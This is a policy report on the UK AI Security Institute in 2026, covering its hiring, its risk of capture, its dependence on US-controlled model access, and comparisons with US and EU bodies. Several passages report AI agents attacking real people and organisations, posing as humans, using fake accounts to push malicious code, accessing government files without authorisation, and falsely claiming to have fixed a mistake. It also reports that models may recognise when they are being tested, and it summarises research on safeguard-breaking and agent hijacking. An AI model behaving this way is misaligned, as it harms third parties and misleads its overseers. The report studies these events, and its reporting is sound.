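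This threshold was awkward for AISI because the Commission goes by salary as well as grade, so a well-paid research engineer who manages nobody can count as a director. In 2024 AISI asked for help, and the Commission tried out "class approvals", in which it agreed in advance on the types of role and on how AISI would assess candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then hire people who met these conditions without seeking approval for each one, as long as it reported the appointments afterwards. The Commission allowed a small number of appointments at first, raised the limit once it trusted AISI's reporting, and has since offered the scheme to other organisations.

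The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at AISI for the six months to September 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), the chief information security officer and several software engineers. Both the Commission and Leung praise the scheme, but neither has said how long AISI now takes to hire someone.

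All 15 appointments under the scheme were for 24 months, so they run out during 2027 unless AISI gets an extension or the appointees win permanent posts in open competition. AISI can hire quickly because the jobs are temporary, but for the same reason it may lose a good part of its senior staff within a few months.

Class approvals also don't speed up security vetting. AISI can hire people of any nationality for many posts, but the chemistry and biology post advertised in its *Research Scientist* listing requires developed vetting, a high level of clearance largely restricted to UK nationals. Secret knowledge of weapons is the best reason for having a state tester, but AISI has the fewest candidates for work that involves it.

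### Why specialists join, and why they leave

AISI cannot match developers' pay, so its advert instead promises access to several unreleased models, ample computing power, opportunities to publish, freedom from the pressure to ship products, and direct influence on how governments handle AI. Other employers offer some of these. A developer's own safety team sees its company's models earlier and probably has more computing power, but it sees no other company's models. A university researcher is freer to publish but usually has to wait until models are released. AISI's appeal is that it combines these benefits and offers a route to ministers that neither employer can.

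The offer has persuaded some people, including Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. He leads a team there that attacks models' safeguards. Some of his colleagues call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they joined out of conviction and do not expect to stay.

AISI's appeal to researchers has limits. They do not learn how developers train the leading models, and the institute keeps much of its research private, which makes it harder for them to build a reputation outside. AISI also does not control its own access to unreleased models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute lost privileged access for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. A long interruption would remove one of the main reasons researchers accept a lower salary.

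Less is known about why people leave. Pay and expiring contracts are the obvious reasons, but not everyone goes to a developer. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at AISI, was at the Constellation Institute when he spoke to GovInsider for *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, though one case is little evidence of a general pattern.

Some turnover may even help, because new recruits from AI developers can bring the institute up to date. At the rate AISI has estimated, the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles about five times in two years, so someone who left a developer two years ago may know little about how it works now. But knowledge of government takes longer to acquire, and an official who has learned which warnings ministers act on is harder to replace than a good programmer.

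### Slackers and zealots

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) examines why an official would bother to become an expert. In the model, some officials care about policy (the zealots) and others do not (the slackers). Expertise takes effort and is valuable only in their work for the government, so nobody acquires it to get a better job elsewhere. The remaining reward is the chance to shape policy. The legislature can offer this by giving officials discretion, the freedom to choose policy themselves, but does so only when it expects to gain.

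A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that a decision made without expertise misses its target by an average squared error of σ², and that an expert can remove this error. Let *w* be how much an official cares about policy, and *c* the cost of becoming an expert. An official with discretion will make the effort if

*w*σ² > *c*.

For a slacker, *w* is zero, so the effort is never worthwhile. A zealot will make the effort if *w* is large enough. But if the legislature takes away discretion, the zealot cannot use the knowledge and so gains nothing from it.

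A zealot will aim for a different target from the one the legislature wants. If the distance between the two targets is *b*, the legislature loses *b*² by delegating and σ² by deciding without expertise, so it delegates when *b*² is smaller. For example, if *b* is 2 and σ² is 9, it loses 4 by delegating and 9 by keeping control, so it does better with the expert even though it dislikes some of what the expert does.

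Gailmard and Patty conclude from their model that a government can have expert officials only if it accepts that those officials will have policy aims of their own. Job security helps to sustain expertise, as does giving control over policy to the officials who care about it.

AISI seems to contradict this. Its staff have no power to decide policy and many are on short contracts, yet it employs more than a hundred technical specialists, mainly because most of them were experts before they arrived. Machine-learning skills are also worth a great deal outside government, contrary to the model's assumption. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found in a related model that agencies need quite different personnel policies depending on whether their staff's expertise has much value in the private sector. AISI struggles mostly to attract and keep experts, and much less to persuade officials to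 become experts.

An adviser whom ministers usually follow also has nearly as much reason to become an expert as an official with the power to decide. If ministers follow an expert's advice with probability *q*, the benefit of being an expert becomes *qw*σ². Burnham's quick response to the directors' letter suggests that AISI has real influence on what the Prime Minister says, but he put no new duty on developers, so its influence on what he does is probably smaller. The model leaves out the say that AISI's staff have in what they study, which may matter as much to a scientist as policy does.

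The model better fits knowledge that people can acquire only in government, such as classified weapons science or how ministers make decisions. A specialist on a two-year contract has little reason to spend the first year learning how Whitehall works, so longer contracts would help most with this kind of knowledge.

If ministers began to ignore AISI, *q* would fall, and the staff who had come for the influence would have the least reason to stay. AISI is too new for this prediction to have been tested. *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?* (Clark and Patty, 2020) models a government that must decide whether to pursue a policy it wants at the risk of losing expert staff. The loss may not show until a disaster, when the government needs those experts. A minister who narrowed AISI's work for political reasons might likewise notice no harm for years.

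The model also gives a reason to be wary of AISI's advice. People who accept a large pay cut to work on AI risk probably worry about it more than most. That worry should have little effect on a count of how often an AI model broke into a network, but it could bias a judgement about whether people will lose control of AI, where the evidence is much less certain. Ministers make the decisions, so the bias matters less than it would in a regulator, although few ministers could spot it themselves.

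### Is the institute too close to the developers?

Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because officials may hope for a job in the industry, depend on its cooperation or come to see things as their former colleagues do. AISI is exposed to all three pressures. It advertises that its staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and those who leave can earn far more at a developer. An official who offends a developer also risks losing access to its next model.

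Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, resolved one kind of conflict of interest by selling his stake after he joined the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Indian Express. He gave up a fortune by selling, but he no longer profits if AISI treats the company gently.

The list of senior appointments is also mildly reassuring. All 15 of AISI's were temporary civil servants, and none was on loan from a developer. Everyone else on the list was on secondment, meaning they worked for the government but kept a job to return to. Movement out of government has caused more concern. In a letter published by UK Parliament in 2026, a committee chair objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, taking a global lobbying role. Clifford's case concerns Downing Street, not AISI's testers,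 but they face a similar temptation.

There is some evidence that AISI protects developers in what it publishes. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found that AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had also run 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, but the results did not name them, so a company choosing a model could not tell which was weakest. AISI may have had a good reason, since naming a model with an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, but anonymity also spared the developers embarrassment.

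The findings were hardly flattering, as AISI got round every model's safeguards. It has since named more of the models it tests, including the two that misbehaved in the July 2026 runs. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* picked out some embarrassing details from AISI's report on them: agents posed as real people, and one falsely claimed to have fixed a mistake. If AISI wanted above all to please Anthropic and OpenAI, it would probably have left out the names.

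AISI's reports that safeguards fail or that agents misbehave are stronger evidence of its independence than its reports of dangerous abilities. A developer may be happy for a government to call its model the most capable attacker yet, but no developer wants to advertise failed safeguards or misbehaving agents. The directors' criticism of current safety techniques in November is also stronger evidence, for the same reason.

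Assumptions that AISI's staff share with AI developers are harder to detect. Some developers' leaders have warned that AI could escape human control, so issuing the same warning does not show that AISI is independent. AISI's staff may be right about the danger and still give too little attention to questions that seldom come up inside AI companies. Outsiders could better check its independence by repeating some of its tests, or by comparing how it treats developers that cooperate with how it treats those that don't.

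The public evidence does not show that AISI has softened a finding to please a developer. But a finding that AISI decided not to publish would be hard to detect from that evidence, and AISI shares much of its research only with selected government agencies and companies.

AISI has some of the usual safeguards against capture:

| Safeguard | What AISI has |
|---|---|
| Public funding | Yes. The government pays for the institute, though developers provide access to their models |
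| Disclosure | In part. The Commission publishes the names and job titles of senior staff hired by exception, but not their previous employers or shareholdings |
| Cooling-off period | Only the general civil-service rules, which let a department delay an official's move to an outside employer or attach conditions. AISI's job advert mentions no extra wait before joining a developer |
| Publication rules | No legal duty to publish. AISI can choose which results to release |

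Bollinger and colleagues regard steady funding from outside the industry as the most valuable safeguard for an independent monitor of AI. AISI has it, but the government is relying on developers for more of its related work. The autumn Budget gave £165 million to a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative, separate from AISI, and techUK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply it with up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. If they supply the full amount, the companies' contribution will be worth more than the government's, at least on paper. (techUK, whose members include technology companies, had also asked the government to give AISI more money. The industry evidently does not see the institute as a threat, which may be because it has no powers.)

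A long cooling-off period would protect AISI's independence but make hiring harder. A specialist might turn down a two-year contract if it meant waiting another year afterwards before working for a developer. Disclosure would hinder hiring less. AISI could publish senior staff's previous employers, their financial interests and, when they leave, where they go. It could also commit to publishing the main results of every test within a fixed time after a model's release, with the dangerous details removed. Staff would then have less discretion over unwelcome findings, and developers would have less to gain by pressuring staff.

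## What happens when a model is withheld from the institute?

AISI has access to unreleased models because developers promised it before the institute existed. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak and agreed to let British experts test their newest models early. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, several of them before release, according to ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian-language account of the institute's first years.

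### What developers gain and what they risk

The agreements that followed are voluntary. AISI says its agreement with Microsoft covers tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, and research on how society can cope with AI. In April 2024 the British and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Late that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release.

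Developers get free expert testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which a developer can fix before criminals discover them. Developers also gain credibility, because a company that calls its own product dangerously powerful may be advertising, and the claim is easier to believe when a government laboratory has checked it. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release, AISI was the only non-American body it allowed to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Cooperation also keeps relations with ministers friendly and probably gives them less reason to legislate.

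The main risk for a developer in sharing a model is bad publicity. In AISI's July 2026 runs, two models attacked real people and organisations, which embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI had partly set up the test wrongly, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* pointed out that the models were not on sale in the configurations AISI used. A developer also has to trust AISI to keep an unreleased model secure while its filters are off. Since the summer of 2026, American developers have had to consider whether sharing a model with Britain will anger their own government.

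### How access stopped and resumed

The US government began to restrict foreign access to American models in June. On the 12th Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid breaking the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

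The Financial Times reported in August that the UK Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the newspaper's coverage by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The company said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Financial Times broke the story about a week later and reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute until launch. In response, a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its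 release just a week earlier.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, addressed the matter that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that AISI could still test some of the world's most capable models before release. (Byrne already had a complaint of his own. In Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, he objected that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting.)

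On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

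The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that Britain would "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, but according to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers could talk to technology executives.

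### Which models did AISI miss?

Officials have confirmed only one missed model by name.

| Model | Did AISI test it before release? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (early September) | Yes | The Cabinet Office and de Zoete |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No | De Zoete's letter, together with Anthropic's announcement |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | Not known | Press reports suggest that the White House's request covered them |
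| Gemini 4 Argon | Tests were under way on 12 October | Narayan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) | Yes | AISI's published results |

The three models in the middle of the table are the hardest to classify. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked them to the White House's request because the two companies had launched them two days before Politico's story, but neither company replied to ITPro's questions. By 26 October AISI had published no evaluation named after Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. This is weak evidence that they were withheld, because AISI had also published none on Argon, which Narayan had said it was testing.

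How long the gap in access lasted is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is only the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. By the time of the Telegraph's report, AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks, and Narayan did not say that the institute had since received it. The only model he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's story.

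Much of the account comes from unnamed sources. Politico relied on the senior US official and one other person with knowledge of the request, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek report of the Politico article. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg about the request. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, in The Business Times, reported that Donald Trump's spokespeople did not immediately answer Reuters about the reversal. British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express, and Narayan's word "retain" fits that position. Still, the request very probably existed, because sources in both governments described it.

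It is less certain that the request explains why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated this as fact, but the Financial Times had found only that some people in Whitehall suspected it, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. American policy is a likelier explanation than a grudge over the embarrassing report on Mythos 5 that AISI had published four weeks before the launch, because Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States. These included the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, which had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

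AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks, which seems inconsistent with the US official's description of a policy for every frontier model. Both can be true if US agencies finished with Astra early enough for Britain to test it afterwards. The White House reportedly wanted to go first and did not ask for a permanent ban.

Even so, an institute that gets access second may have no chance to test a model before release. AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, shortly before its launch. In June Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary process under which developers would share models with the US government 30 days before wider release, according to University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. If US agencies took all 30 days, an ally waiting its turn would first see the model when customers did. American defenders would have a month's head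 start in fixing software that British hospitals and banks also use.

### Can another government switch the institute off?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more models to be withheld. He wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for longer than the next two years "is unserious". In The Next Web's summary of his reasoning, Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thinks that an institute which waits for companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory.

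Optimists can point to GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested while it had no access to Mythos 5.1. The Next Web suggested in September that the next launches would settle whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November settled the question for OpenAI. There is less public evidence about Anthropic, though it was still working with AISI in October. On 23 October each published an analysis of the July incident, and both found that newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that better training might be part of the reason. AISI said it could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

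That disagreement is also some evidence of AISI's independence. AISI declined to endorse Anthropic's more flattering explanation less than two weeks after Narayan had announced that access was safe. On 28 September, while access was still in doubt, it had also published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks.

Good relationships clearly helped. Narayan's government could not legally force Anthropic to hand over a model, but within three weeks of Politico's report it had persuaded the US government to change its position. Britain also had something to offer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, so the United States loses useful test results when it shuts Britain out.

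But Washington decided both to impose the restriction and to lift it. The White House could interrupt AISI's main work without a new law, and it took a minister's lobbying, and perhaps the King's help, for Britain to resume it. A dispute over an unrelated issue could bring the restriction back. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, has already suggested that Britain would get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less. He doesn't speak for the White House, but a future US administration could easily link the two issues as well.

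McBride is therefore right about the dependence, even if his figure of two years is a guess. Narayan nearly conceded the point when Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, replying that a country that depends on foreign technology has to be realistic about how long any agreement will last, as NDTV Profit reported. He wants Britain to develop more technology of its own, which will take years in a country where no major AI developer is headquartered.

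### What a British law could reach

Parliament could forbid a developer to sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, and fine the developer's British subsidiary for breaking the rule. The developer would then have to submit the model or give up its British sales. Most developers would probably submit if the test took a few days. If it took months, they might launch late in Britain, and British firms would have to wait for tools that their foreign competitors were already using.

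Such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, so there were no sales in Britain to forbid.

Parliament could go further and bar a company from selling its other products in Britain unless it submitted every frontier model it trained, wherever it kept them. Anthropic would then have risked its existing British revenue by withholding Mythos 5.1. But a British court could not make engineers in San Francisco send a copy to London. It could only punish the company through its staff, property and income in Britain, and the company could decide that withholding the model was worth the penalty.

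The law would be weakest against a direct order from the US government. Lutnick's June directive shows that the government can forbid a company to share a model with foreigners. A developer facing both such an order and a British duty to share the model would almost certainly obey the United States, which has power over its headquarters and most of its staff.

The September case was slightly different because Politico described a request, not an order. A British legal duty might have given Anthropic and OpenAI a respectable reason to refuse. It might also have led the White House to issue an order, which would have been harder for Narayan to reverse through talks. It is also unclear how voluntary such requests are. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in August that the White House described participation in its access programme as voluntary, while CNBC's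 sources said the White House was dictating who received the models.

A model can also endanger a country where nobody sells it. In September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard. Mint reported that the intrusion happened during testing. A rule about sales would have given Australia no chance to examine that model first. Criminal law might apply to the break-in, but a prosecution would come too late to serve as a warning.

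### What testing after release can still do

Once a model is on the market, AISI can usually buy access like any other customer. It can then test the safeguards in the public version, which may not have been final before release. If it finds a problem, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can still add filters or withdraw it. In June, US authorities learned of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models after their release, and Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide for several weeks. AISI would have to persuade a developer to do this, because it lacks the US government's power to order it.

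When a model is withheld, AISI cannot measure its full ability. An ordinary customer cannot switch off the filters, so when the model refuses to plan a cyber-attack, testers with only that access cannot tell whether it lacks the skill.

AISI needs no permission to test open-weight models and can repeat its tests as often as it likes. In 2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If Washington cut Britain off completely, AISI could therefore still follow the frontier about half a year behind. This would be good enough for studying trends but a poor basis for a warning, since anyone could already download the models it was testing.

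Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help to set standards for the private firms that test AI for critical national infrastructure. A national accreditation body could then certify those firms. Ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit. The idea has some merit because the government and the operators of power stations, as customers, can refuse to buy untested models without waiting for Parliament.

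AISI cannot use purchases or contracts to gain access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer releases only to chosen organisations in another country. Developers restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so these are the models AISI would most want to see. It would have to rely on what American testers were willing to share about them. Other countries have the same problem. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that when national institutes met in Seoul in July, after the restrictions on Mythos, delegates asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action by Washington.

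## How do other countries' bodies compare?

AISI has two main counterparts abroad. CAISSI, in the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, much as AISI does. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The table compares all three at the start of December 2026.

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
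|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision by a minister | Decision by the government, with voluntary agreements | The AI Act, which binds companies directly |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and fine |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Enough money for perhaps 30 specialists | More than 125 of all kinds in 2025 |
| Annual budget | About £60 million, before the extra £120 million in the autumn Budget | About $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
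| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary; interrupted in autumn 2026 | Voluntary, often with safeguards removed | Little; its powers apply mainly once a model is on the market |
| Freedom to publish | Chooses what to publish | Reportedly told in June 2026 to stop | The Commission decides, and must protect trade secrets |
| Distance from ministers | In the Prime Minister's department | In the Commerce Department, but reportedly answering informally to the White House | In the Commission, under a commissioner |

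### The United States

Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency of the Commerce Department. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025, which did not close the institute but left it vulnerable. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, and judged the institute "effectively done for".

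In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government, according to NIST (2025). He also gave it a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

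CAISSI's aims go beyond testing AI models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISSI also compares American models with Chinese ones, and foreign governments that read those comparisons have to take into account that it is meant to promote the American side.

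#### What it tests, and how

Like AISI, CAISSI gets models by asking developers for them. Its agreements with developers provide access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March. Testers need the waiver because their job includes attacking a model's safeguards, which the terms usually forbid.

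In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. AISI had studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, so the American centre's output was respectable for its size, although the two counts are not directly comparable because one model may account for several evaluations.

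The May agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, but it also chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security. Their experts can take part in tests and comment on the methods. The taskforce probably gives CAISI access to people with secret knowledge whom a small civilian team could not employ, much as defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre do for AISI.

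Some of the centre's research is original. It has studied agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries them out as if its user had given them. For this work, staff built a copy of an office software suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. The centre also built a system that evolves such attacks by trying many versions, keeping the most successful and varying them again. The system then measures how much searching each model withstands. NIST chose this design because real attackers adapt, so a fixed list of attacks often makes a model look safer than it is.

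#### A small budget

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put CAISSI's allocation in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If the British government spreads the new money from the autumn Budget over four years, that fraction will fall to about a twelfth.

The centre had slightly more money until recently. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted about $15 million for the financial year that ended in September 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

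Pay explains little of the difference between AISI and CAISI. IFP based its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the most the ordinary federal pay scale allowed in Washington in 2025. AISI's best-paid technical staff earn almost exactly the same, and NIST can pay senior scientists more under special rules. AISI employs many more people than CAISI. According to NIST, CAISI's cyber team is not recruiting, although cyber-attack is the risk that has worried both governments most this year.

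IFP estimated that the tasks the Trump administration has given the centre would cost $84 million a year in full, or $26 million in a reduced version. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the financial year 2027, a request it had prepared before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, so its total deserves some caution, but it lists its assumptions, and the total is close to what Britain already spends.

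IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of public spending to testing as Britain does. The absolute sums are the fairer comparison, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much in a country whose government spends ten times as much.

The effects of the shortage are easier to see in the response to Mythos Preview. In the days after its release, the White House hurriedly formed a taskforce, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. Weeks later CISA, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. IFP blames a lack of preparation despite more than a year of warning. A bigger testing centre could have warned other agencies sooner, but it would not necessarily have given CISA access, which also depended on coordination.

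#### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the centre appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House forced him out within days, after it realised where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report summarised by MeriTalk. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July without giving a reason.

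Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head. Raman is an engineer and a former dean at Purdue University, so he has relevant experience, but he also has to run NIST, which is much larger than the centre. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

Britain has treated experience at a developer as an asset, as Jade Leung's rise at AISI shows. Burns's removal shows that, besides the usual risk of capture, a government may reject an expert because his former employer has fallen out of favour. Very few people can test frontier models well, and most of them have worked for one of a handful of companies. An administration that excludes one company's former staff shrinks an already small pool of candidates and warns other potential applicants.

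#### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, though testing continued inside government. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, said the halt would last while officials implemented a new executive order. The officials also told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

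The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the same month the centre and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, which is also Chinese. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news on the centre's website. CAISSI seems to be allowed to publish its findings on Chinese models but not on American ones, though two reports are weak evidence of a rule.

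Those two reports were still useful. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight system when it was released in June. Its general ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. The cyber result fits AISI's estimate of the lag. If CAISI had wanted to flatter American companies, it would have reported a longer lag, so the agreement is some evidence that its promotional aims have not distorted its measurements.

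AISI publishes its main results but withholds the dangerous details, since a full account of what a model can break into might help an attacker choose a tool. Officials could defend the order on the same security grounds, but a total ban on publishing findings about American models also keeps those findings from hospitals, banks and other institutes that could use them.

The developers did not welcome the change. OpenAI told officials that CAISI was important and asked them to give it more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's support was self-interested as well as public-spirited, because the alternative to CAISI, a civilian centre with no powers, was a larger role for security agencies, which might judge a model too risky and slow its launch.

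#### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the technology news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

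Four weeks later the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported a looser arrangement in which officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts describe the centre moving closer to the White House, though it formally remains in the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives this second view some support, since AISI's budget rose after it moved into the Prime Minister's department.

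The important difference is what the public can see. AISI still reports misbehaviour by American models, whereas CAISSI's overseers have told it to stop reporting. If they changed one of its conclusions, nobody outside the government would have an earlier version to compare it with.

Another objection, from Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, is that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Critics said much the same when AISI dropped bias from its remit, which suggests that the narrower focus has less to do with Trump than with AI as a subject. Ministers in both countries pay most attention to AI when it threatens national security.

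#### Who holds the legal power

CAISSI cannot require a developer to do anything. Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework for sharing models and explicitly did not authorise licensing or compulsory clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not know what the government expected of developers, even if developers could.

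The US government has power over AI developers, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick showed in June when he ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The Commerce Department and the White House hold that power. As in Britain, the testing body advises politicians, who decide what to do.

The administration has meanwhile asked companies to arrange more of the checking themselves. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump in September. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation that works on technology, asked what role government testing would have if developers were encouraged to hire their own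 evaluators.

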